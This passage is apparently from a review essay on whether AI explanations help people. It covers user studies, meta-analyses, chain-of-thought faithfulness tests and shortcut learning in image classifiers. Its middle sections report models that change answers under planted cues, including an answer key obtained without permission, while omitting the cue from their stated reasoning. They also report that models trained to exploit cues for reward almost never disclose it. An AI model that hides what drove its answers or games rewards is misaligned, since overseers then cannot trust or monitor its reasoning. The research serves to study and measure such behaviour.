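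Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. Others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted words that LIME had identified as important to the answer. For the logic questions, the researchers wrote short arguments themselves because no automatic method produced reasonable ones.

On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82 per cent right. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they got 89 per cent, better than either they or the AI did alone. With an explanation of the answer as well, they got 88 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either.

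On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out in the averages. On the book reviews, however, the explanation improved accuracy by about 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot, so participants had learned to rely on it less.

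They also tried showing people the case against the AI's answer whenever its confidence was low. This made people less likely to accept uncertain predictions, as intended, but did not significantly raise their accuracy; doubting a prediction only helps if they can then work out the right answer.

Participants liked some of these explanations anyway. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent of those who saw the adaptive explanations with highlights chosen by a person called the AI's help useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only the AI's confidence. Researchers who had asked only for opinions would have concluded that these explanations worked.

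### A model simple enough to follow

LIME's highlights are a post hoc explanation, so these results might be due to a mismatch between the explanation and how the model works. A transparent model avoids this problem because people can see exactly how it works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing this helps people make better use of a model.

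Across four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model, a simple formula that added a fixed amount for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. Versions of the formula used either two or eight features, and only some participants could see the formula. The researchers chose apartments for which the versions gave the same rounded prediction, with one exception, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

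People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so in that sense they understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model as a black box. Following the predictions more closely would have helped, because participants were on average less accurate than the model.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added 350,000 dollars per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced this apartment far too high. In the first experiment, people who could see the model's formula corrected it less than people who could not, even though the formula showed them the amount added per bathroom. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

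Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment, they tested this by telling some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With the warning, people corrected the model's prediction more, and those who saw the formula no longer did significantly worse than those who didn't. Seeing the formula also did no harm in the third experiment, where participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. Both changes are easy to make, and neither involves a better explanation.

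The visible formula was more useful to the researchers than to the participants. The researchers designed the three-bathroom apartment by working out from the formula where it would fail, which would have been harder with a black box. They were looking for a weakness and had time to find it, whereas the participants were pricing one apartment after another.

### Explanations that are easy to check

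Vasconcelos and colleagues offer a reason for such disappointing results. Checking a prediction takes effort, and people will often accept it unchecked if the explanation doesn't make checking much easier. If someone has to answer a question about a passage, for example, reading the AI's written reasons may take about as long as reading the passage. So an explanation should reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

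Five studies tested this with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. The explanation highlighted the route to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the mistake.

On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance. On the largest (50 by 50 squares), it reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. When the researchers gave the same route as written directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as with no explanation. When they coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw that version.

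People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. This suggests that over-reliance is partly a choice about how much effort to make, and that experiments that pay participants little may exaggerate it.

The theory fits the evidence well, but the maze is an unusually favourable case because a route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right. A saliency map on an X-ray doesn't establish whether the patient has pneumonia, so the doctor must still decide. The simulated AI's explanations also always exposed its mistakes, whereas a real model can make a wrong prediction for reasons that look sensible.

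Another approach is to make people think before they accept advice, for instance by making them wait for the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe earlier work in which such measures led people to accept fewer wrong predictions, but also fewer right ones. Participants did best under the conditions they liked and trusted least. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) review 35 studies of over-reliance. They find that explanations often fail to prevent it and recommend designs that get people to verify the advice themselves. Explanations that are too technical or too simple may increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI.

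### Clinicians and biased models

Online workers judging beer reviews have little at stake and no special training, so experts might make better use of explanations. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised study of clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states. There were 572 participants, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology trade press report. Each worked through nine written cases of hospital patients, six of which came with AI predictions. Some clinicians also saw explanations, which marked regions on the patient's image.

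Some predictions came from ordinary models and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with an ordinary model and explanations than without AI. With a biased model, it fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce this drop.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations openly showed that the biased models used irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians know that bone density is not evidence of lung disease, so the explanations did contain the clue they needed. The quality testers in the dog-breed experiments had similar trouble acting on what the maps showed.

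Explanations add little even when nobody has tampered with the model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of the field, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent when they also had a saliency map. The gain from adding the saliency map was not statistically significant. The surgeons went through the three conditions in sequence, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

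### What the combined results show

Experiments differ in their tasks, participants and explanations, so several researchers have pooled their results in meta-analyses. These express effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual scores vary. In the beer task, the standard deviation among unaided participants was 9 percentage points, so an effect of 0.5 would mean a gain of about 4.5 points.

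*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled nine articles, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) pooled 14, and *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 27. All three analyses cover only classification tasks, in which people choose between set answers. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals, a rough guide to the uncertainty in each average.

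| Meta-analysis | AI with explanation, compared with no AI | AI with explanation, compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag, 2024 | 0.48 (0.21 to 0.75) | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.18) |
| Haag, 2026 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

"AI alone" here means that people saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. The estimates have hardly changed as the number of studies tripled. People do considerably better with an explained AI than with no AI (0.52), but the estimated difference between explained AI and AI alone is only 0.09, so nearly all of the benefit seems to come from the prediction. Given the spread of scores in the beer task, 0.52 would be nearly 5 percentage points and 0.09 less than one.

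Even 0.09 is probably too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning flaws in its design, conduct or reporting that could distort the result. Researchers often left out details of how they had assigned people to groups, or excluded many participants from the analysis. Explanations had an average effect of 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. By contrast, the benefit of an explained AI over no AI was, if anything, larger in studies with a lower risk of bias.

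Even if the average effect is near zero, explanations could help a lot in some settings and do harm in others. Schemmer and colleagues calculated that the true effect in a new study might be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. The results looked more uniform in Haag's larger dataset. When Haag removed five unusual results out of 68, the rest varied little more than chance would produce, and the average was still only 0.10. Haag suggests that the effect depends heavily on the task. The maze experiments make this plausible, but the pooled data give it only modest support.

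The type of explanation didn't clearly matter either. The average effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled more than 100 experiments, some with explanations and some without. They used a stricter standard, comparing people who had AI help with the better of the people alone and the AI alone. The combination did worse on average, by 0.23 standard deviations. It tended to do better than both when people alone were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI when the AI was more accurate.

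This is compatible with the other meta-analyses. In the invented example, the explanation raised accuracy from 72 to 78 per cent, which Haag would count as a benefit. Vaccaro and colleagues would count both figures as losses, because the model alone scores 80. A hospital legally required to keep a doctor in charge may care more about Haag's comparison. A hospital deciding whether a doctor should review the model's output needs the comparison with the model alone.

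More recent evidence is even less favourable. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) estimates an average loss of 0.35. It is a meta-analysis that AI agents update as new studies appear, following a method its researchers fixed in advance. Better models may be part of the reason for the larger loss, since overruling a model is more likely to be a mistake when the model is more often right.

### Whether people need time to learn

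People might need practice before they can use explanations, and most experiments give them very little. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. A typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants' answers were right. Without that feedback, participants cannot learn which explanations tend to accompany mistakes.

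Berger and colleagues counted only 10 of the 74 studies as giving feedback in any of their conditions. They compared results with and without feedback, again measuring the combination of person and AI against whichever of the two did better alone. When people had explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. When they had both, it did better by 0.30, although the range of plausible values, from −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations.

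Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. The pattern fits that idea, but the evidence is thin, because the figure for explanations with feedback rests on 24 results and no study randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. Studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways, such as easier tasks or a weaker AI. The effect went in the same direction when Berger and colleagues allowed for a dozen such differences one at a time, but they accept that the results are correlational and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

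The experiment by Bansal and colleagues is a reason for caution. Participants learned after every case whether they had been right, and on all three tasks people with AI help outperformed both unaided people and the AI, as Berger and colleagues would predict. But participants who saw only the AI's confidence did just as well as those who also saw explanations, so the explanations cannot have caused the improvement. Fifty reviews may be too few to learn from, though, and average scores may not show improvement towards the end of a session.

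Feedback is also scarce in many jobs where people want explanations. A bank doesn't find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan, and a doctor may learn the true diagnosis weeks later or never. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that people learn poorly from delayed or unreliable feedback. If explanations work only alongside prompt and accurate feedback, they will be most useful in training, where an instructor can supply the answers.

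Two experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know* found a benefit without feedback, though of a different kind. In one, 149 German estate agents estimated apartment prices, and in the other, 200 finance and insurance professionals predicted whether borrowers would repay their loans. For each case, participants could make the prediction themselves or hand it over to an AI without seeing its prediction. Before starting, some saw SHAP plots of how the AI generally used each feature, with three examples, while others saw no explanation.

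The explanation made people better at judging their own ability. Their confidence matched their performance more closely, and they handed over more cases and made better choices about which ones to hand over. This happened mainly when the plots showed that the AI's reasoning differed from theirs, which made them less overconfident. For example, a loan officer who sees that the AI relies heavily on whether an applicant is a new client may realise that she has been misjudging new clients.

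These participants didn't have to judge whether a particular prediction was right, so the result doesn't conflict with the small effects in the meta-analyses. It suggests that studying an explanation of the whole model once in advance can help people decide which cases to delegate. That is a useful form of appropriate reliance, but such an explanation doesn't give people a reason for an individual decision.

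### The person on the other side of the decision

In almost all of these experiments, the participant plays the supervisor and is scored on whether the final answer is correct. Someone affected by the decision may need something else, such as a good reason for it. Suppose a model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode, and she would have defaulted. A loan officer who accepts the prediction would be scored as accurate and as relying on the model appropriately, even though the applicant still has no good reason for the refusal.

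The experiments also provide little evidence about whether she would get the true reason. People, not the AI, wrote the arguments for the logic questions, and the maze routes came from a program that only imitated an AI. This was sensible because the researchers wanted to know whether good explanations would help if available. But an explanation could raise accuracy in such a test without being faithful to any model.

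The mismatch is clearest for counterfactual explanations. In Haag's analysis, their average effect was −0.02, so they did not help people classify cases. But Wachter and colleagues designed them partly to help people understand and contest decisions about themselves. A fairer test would give refused applicants different explanations, plant an error in some of their files, such as the transposed digits in Buchholz's example, and count how many applicants found the error and got the decision changed.

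## Tests of the reasons language models give for their own answers

Bansal and colleagues had to write the arguments for their logic questions themselves, but current language models can write a fluent argument for almost any answer. Many researchers treat this text as an explanation of the model. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) looked at 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought and estimated that 244 of them, including 16 of the 42 medical papers, also present the chain of thought as a way to interpret the model.

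### Why a convincing reason may be false

A model produces its reasons the same way it produces its answers, one word at a time, and nothing in that process forces the reasons to match what decided the answer. Reasoning written before the answer is more promising than a justification written afterwards, because the model takes its earlier text into account as it continues. But other parts of the prompt also influence the answer, and the reasoning may not mention them.

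Training may encourage such omissions. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, note that developers have usually trained chat models with a reward model, a second network that scores whole responses by how much people would like them. The reward model has no information about whether the answer would have been different if, say, the user had not mentioned a professor's opinion. A response in which the chat model says it followed the professor may just look like muddled thinking. Chua and Evans had no access to the real reward models, so they used GPT-4o as a substitute, and it gave higher scores to responses that left the influence out. Some developers avoid this pressure on the reasoning text. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025), the company does not train on the model's chain of thought.

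### Adding a cue and checking whether the reasons mention it

Nobody knows all the causes of a model's answer, but an experimenter can add a known cause and check whether it appears in the model's stated reasons. Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced this design by putting misleading features into prompts, such as a suggested answer or a pattern in the position of the correct options. These features changed the models' answers but did not appear in their written reasoning.

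Chua and Evans give the example of a model answering a multiple-choice exam question about which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. The model correctly chooses the Mississippian culture. When the researchers add to the prompt that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is Hohokam, the model switches to Hohokam. In one response, it writes that Mississippian fits best but that it will respect the professor's choice. In another, it falsely writes that the Hohokam were the temple-mound builders and doesn't mention the professor.

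The test counts only cases in which the model switches to the answer the cue suggests. A second language model then judges whether the first model's reasoning describes the cue's effect, and repeating the cue isn't enough. Answers also switch by chance 1 to 5 per cent of the time, so the researchers chose cues that usually changed 10 to 30 per cent of answers.

They compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length before answering. The table shows how often the models' reasoning described a cue that had changed their answer.

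| Cue | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside the suggested answer | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for the suggested answer | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as if the model had already given it | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

Reasoning models did much better on most cues but still did badly on some. When the user doubted a correct answer and asked "Are you sure?", all the models abandoned answers without describing the user's influence.

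Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two reasoning models with six types of cue. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cues that had changed its answers 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Chen and colleagues also found that rewarding correct answers improved these rates only modestly before the gains levelled off. When training taught a model to exploit cues for reward, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time. These results cast some doubt on Chua and Evans's suspicion that reasoning models do better because developers reward mainly their final answers. Such rewards may put less pressure on the written reasoning, but they evidently don't ensure that it is complete.

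Young's own study covers 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. On 498 questions, five types of written cue changed 10,276 answers. The reasoning acknowledged the cue in 39.7 per cent of these cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. Larger models did not reliably acknowledge cues more often.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, possible changes to the model, and a different standard for what counts as acknowledgement. The standard greatly affects the score. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young judged the same 10,276 cases in several ways. One method searched for telltale phrases, such as a reference to the professor. Another used a language model to judge whether the reasoning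 presented the answer as depending on the cue.

| Cue | Telltale phrase present | Judged to depend on the cue |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 67.9% | 35.5% |
| A professor's opinion | 96.8% | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 79.8% | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 87.7% | 79.4% |
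| All five | 74.4% | 69.7% |

The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half of the cases the judge did not classify his opinion as a stated reason for the answer. A third method, which combined the phrase search with a panel of three models, gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent. This method ranked Qwen3.5-27B first of the 12 models, while the single judge ranked it seventh. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and a claim that one model is more faithful than another should be based on tests that use the same cues and the same judge.

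Young also found that the models mentioned the cue far more often in their reasoning than in their final answers, which are often all that a user reads. By a rough keyword count, the cue appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts and 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, but the prompt may explain the gap instead, because it told them to select exactly one option, which left little reason to discuss anything else in the answer.

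Cue tests may also become less useful as models improve. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that newer models are misled by planted cues less often, which leaves fewer cases to judge. It quotes the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic said it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

Models also give unfaithful reasoning when the prompt contains no planted cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found it with naturally worded questions, though less often in reasoning models. For example, a model may answer yes both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X, and give an argument each time. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, describe a model that had to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them.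 It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 attempts, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 attempts.

### Does leaving out a cue make the reasons useless?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that cue tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A network's computation is spread across many parts that work at once, so any readable account has to leave something out.

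They took responses from three small models that had failed the cue test and replaced the reasoning with three dots. This changed more than 20 per cent of the answers in many settings, and 60 per cent in one. The reasoning had contributed to those answers even though it did not mention the cue. They also generated many responses to each question. For Gemma 3 4B, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90 per cent. For the other two models it stayed below half. When the cue was black squares or metadata, generating more responses hardly raised the chance that one would mention it.

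These results show that failing the cue test does not prove the reasoning had no effect on the answer. They are less reassuring for a supervisor, who normally sees one response rather than 16. Reasoning can also contribute to an answer by justifying whatever the professor suggested. Removing it would then change the answer, but a reader would still misunderstand why the model favoured that answer in the first place. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* interprets the experiment by Turpin and colleagues more narrowly, as a refutation of the simple picture in which the question shapes the reasoning and the reasoning alone determines the answer.

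METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, offers a different defence, suggesting that the chain of thought be treated as a scratchpad instead of an account of what influenced the answer. A model does not need to write down something it can use in a single step, but it does need to write down a long calculation. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tests this by giving models clues to mathematics problems they could not solve on their own. Some clues gave the answer directly. Others required work, such as a fake software record that gave the answer as the length of a phrase plus 4,002.

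METR counted reasoning as informative if it either disclosed the use of a clue or showed every major step of working the clue out. For example, a model might write that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2 and adding 7, which misstates where the calculation came from but still shows it. In 21,272 runs with clues too hard to use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly met neither condition. Another language model, which was given the reasoning but not the clue, detected 99.3 per cent of the cases in which a model had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of the honest solutions.

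The detector did almost as well on trivial clues, which the reasoning often failed to mention. It probably succeeded because a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious without a real solution. To get enough cases, METR had to use an unnatural prompt that pushed the models to follow the clues, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise tended to ignore them.

METR's defence works best for behaviour that takes planning or calculation. It is much weaker for a model that refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode. The model can use the postcode without writing out any steps, and a refusal that cites the applicant's income instead would look ordinary.

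### Predicting the model's other answers

The second kind of test measures whether an explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In forward simulation, the reader predicts the model's answer to the question being explained. In counterfactual simulation, the reader has already seen that answer and predicts the model's answer to an altered question. Counterfactual simulation is harder to pass by accident, because an explanation can easily reveal the answer to the original question.

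*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* turns the counterfactual version into a score. If *a* is the share of correct predictions without the explanation and *b* the share with it, then

gain = *b* − *a*

normalised gain = (*b* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

The second formula divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible. In an invented example, a model predicts heart disease for a 62-year-old man with chest pain and explains that his age was decisive. A reader then guesses the model's predictions for 100 patients who differ from him in one or two respects. Without the explanation, the reader assumes that a 45-year-old with the same symptoms will also get a positive prediction. With it, the reader correctly guesses a negative one. The results for all 100 patients are as follows.

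| | Number of patients |
|---|---|
| Correct without the explanation | 80 |
| Wrong guesses that the explanation corrects | 10 |
| Correct guesses that the explanation spoils | 4 |
| Correct with the explanation | 86 |

The gain is 0.86 − 0.80 = 0.06, and the normalised gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30. The explanation reduced the reader's errors by 30 per cent on balance, although it also caused four new ones. If the reader had guessed only 76 answers correctly with the explanation, the normalised gain would have been −0.20.

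The study applied this to 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, using 7,000 pairs of questions. Most of the pairs came from standard datasets that describe people such as patients, employees or bank customers. Five language models, some of them among the 18, acted as readers. Every model's explanations made the readers more accurate, with a normalised gain of 11.0 to 36.5 per cent, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five readers guessed wrongly after seeing them. For the leading models, the figure was about 7 per cent.

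An explanation could help simply because it describes how any sensible model would treat the case. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one that a model from another family had written for the same answer. The score fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0 to 33.2 per cent for the Gemma models. The researchers take these drops as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. They may be right, but about nine tenths of the benefit remained after the swap, so most of it did not depend on such knowledge.

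Karvonen and colleagues used a different method and found no such privileged knowledge. They trained each of two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect its own behaviour and the other's. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did.

People can also benefit from these explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked people and language models to predict a model's answers to altered versions of yes-or-no questions that need some background knowledge. Both groups were more accurate when they saw the model's explanations. A weaker language model gained about 30 percentage points and a stronger one about 15, since the stronger one already predicted well without help. Reasoning written before the answer was no more useful than a justification written afterwards, which is a little surprising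 if the reasoning is supposed to show more directly how the model reached its answer.

The least favourable result comes from behaviour people would most want explained. Karvonen and colleagues had an AI agent search real conversations for odd responses and edit the prompts to find their causes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", with the code otherwise unchanged, reduced this to 1 in 30, so the names had apparently misled the model.

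They then asked two Qwen models to explain their own odd behaviour. Five language models tried to predict whether particular edits would change that behaviour, and they did no better with the explanations than with the conversation alone. Training the Qwen models on the results of such investigations helped the weaker predicting models but misled the stronger ones, because the new explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. In a separate test on Gemma and a Qwen model, tools that read the activations, including sparse autoencoders, did not improve predictions either.

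Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference in tasks may explain the contrast with *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. A patient record has a few features, all visible, so an explanation that identifies the important ones narrows the possibilities considerably. In a long conversation, the cause could be a single phrase that nobody would think to mention.

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that let another model predict their answers. This training raised a score for detecting the influence of planted cues by 35 points, but improved predictions on ordinary related questions by only 2 points. The improvement with cues did not carry over to cues that argued against an answer instead of for one. A developer could therefore report excellent results on cue tests while the model's other explanations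 remained about as informative as before.

### Whether an accurate reason is a good one

Both tests concern what drove an answer, and a model can pass them with bad reasons. Hase and Potts state that their training does not try to change which evidence a model relies on. A trained model may defer to the supposed professor as readily as before, as long as its reasoning reveals this. In the question about temple-mound builders, the response that passes the cue test gives a wrong answer and cites deference to a professor as the reason.

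A reader can often assess a factual answer without a faithful account of how the model reached it. Someone who knows the archaeology can reject the claim about the Hohokam without knowing that a professor's opinion prompted it. Likewise, a valid proof justifies its conclusion however the model arrived at it. Faithfulness matters more when the decision is about a person because, as Fleisher argues, the reasons given to that person must be true of the actual decision.

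The prediction test can show that a model does not follow the reason it gives, even when many people would accept that reason. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes a dilemma in which a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. But when the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Explanations helped less on moral dilemmas than on any of the study's other six sets of questions, with a normalised gain of 6.0 per cent, compared with 42.8 per cent for diabetes.

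A high score does not mean that the model's reasons are good. If a lender's model refused everyone from a certain postcode and its explanations gave the postcode as the reason, a reader could predict every refusal and the explanations would score a perfect 1, even though a postcode is a bad reason to refuse a loan. The explanations would still tell the refused applicants exactly what to contest.

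## Comparisons with outside data: do explanations show whether a model will generalise?

Predicting how a model will perform on data from elsewhere is a harder version of predicting its answers to slightly altered questions. The usual test set can't show this, because it shares the peculiarities of the training data. Performance can drop even within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, studied a network that detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The network scored 0.76 (0.5 is guesswork and 1 is a perfect ranking) on test images from its original collection, but 0.67 on a second collection from the same institution, which overlapped with the first in time and continued for almost a year after the first ended.

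An explanation helps if it lets someone correctly forecast how a model will perform on outside data before she sees those data. She might forecast which of two models will do better at another hospital, or which individual predictions will be wrong there. Her forecast should also be more accurate than any she could make without the explanation, for example by assuming that the model's most confident predictions are right. Explaining a failure after an outside test has revealed it is easier and proves less, because the investigator already knows there is something to find.

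### Choosing between two text classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues ran an early test of this kind with two classifiers that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, all from a well-known collection of internet discussions. One classifier learned from the original posts. For the other, the researchers first removed many features that they didn't expect to carry over to other texts. For example, the word "Posting", part of the message headers, appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, 99 per cent of them in the atheism class. The researchers gathered 819 web pages on each subject as outside data.

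| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The classifier with the higher held-out score was the worse one. The researchers asked online workers, who knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning, which classifier would do better in the real world. The workers saw six posts, with up to six influential words marked for each classifier. The words came either from LIME or from the simpler method of removing words one at a time. The posts were either a random sample or a varied selection that covered as many of the influential words as possible. Each of the four conditions had 100 workers. Workers were good at identifying the cleaned classifier in all four, and did best with LIME and the varied selection.

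This was a real forecast, since the workers never saw the web pages. But every worker saw explanations of some kind, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would have chosen from the posts and predictions alone. The workers also only had to choose the better of two classifiers, and they could not have learned from the marked words that the better one would still get 31 per cent of the web pages wrong.

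### Shortcuts that nobody planted

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a flawed wolf and husky classifier, and they knew what was wrong with the newsgroup posts before they recruited participants. Finding a shortcut that nobody has noticed is harder. Researchers often call such shortcuts Clever Hans effects, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans relied on the subtle facial expressions of the people questioning him and couldn't answer when he couldn't see a face.

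*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep neural network with an older kind of image classifier on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses in the test images very accurately. The researchers then made heatmaps (saliency maps) by passing each model's output back through the model and dividing it among the pixels. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. For some photographs, the older classifier's heatmaps highlighted the bottom left corner, which contained a tag naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. When the researchers cut the tag out, the older classifier became much less sure that it was looking at a horse. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to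 "horse".

Finding the tag this way meant looking at heatmaps one by one. To speed this up, Lapuschkin and colleagues made a heatmap for every horse photograph and used an algorithm to group those that highlighted similar areas, so that a person could look at just a few examples from each group. The four groups were: a horse with its rider, a tag on an upright photograph, a tag on a wide photograph, and hurdles or other riding equipment. The same procedure revealed a fault in the neural network that they had missed when inspecting its heatmaps by hand. The researchers had padded the edges of images to make them square, as the network required. In aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat it as a sign of an aeroplane.

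In both cases the explanation exposed the fault first, and edited images confirmed it. Lapuschkin and colleagues expect the older classifier to fail to detect horses in real-world photographs, but this is an inference. Most of the horse photographs had no tag, and the classifier could also use the horse, the rider and the hurdles, so its accuracy elsewhere might fall slightly or a great deal, and the heatmaps can't show which.

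For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A model trained on images from NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

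Part of the higher score came from identifying the hospital where an image was taken. Pneumonia was present in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2 per cent of the NIH images, so a rule based only on the hospital would have scored 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested the model on each hospital's images separately, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

The researchers turned to heatmaps only after these tests. They trained a second network to identify the hospital from the X-ray, and it was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. Its heatmaps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left and right. But the tokens were only one of many clues. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of them, on average, were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per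 cent certainty. A heatmap is of little use when clues are spread across most of the image. These heatmaps also explained the network that identified hospitals, not the one that detected pneumonia, so they show which clues were available but not which ones the pneumonia model used.

Zech and colleagues got stronger evidence from an experiment that needed no explanations. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and trained a model on each group. The overall rate of pneumonia was the same in every group, but the cases were split differently between the hospitals.

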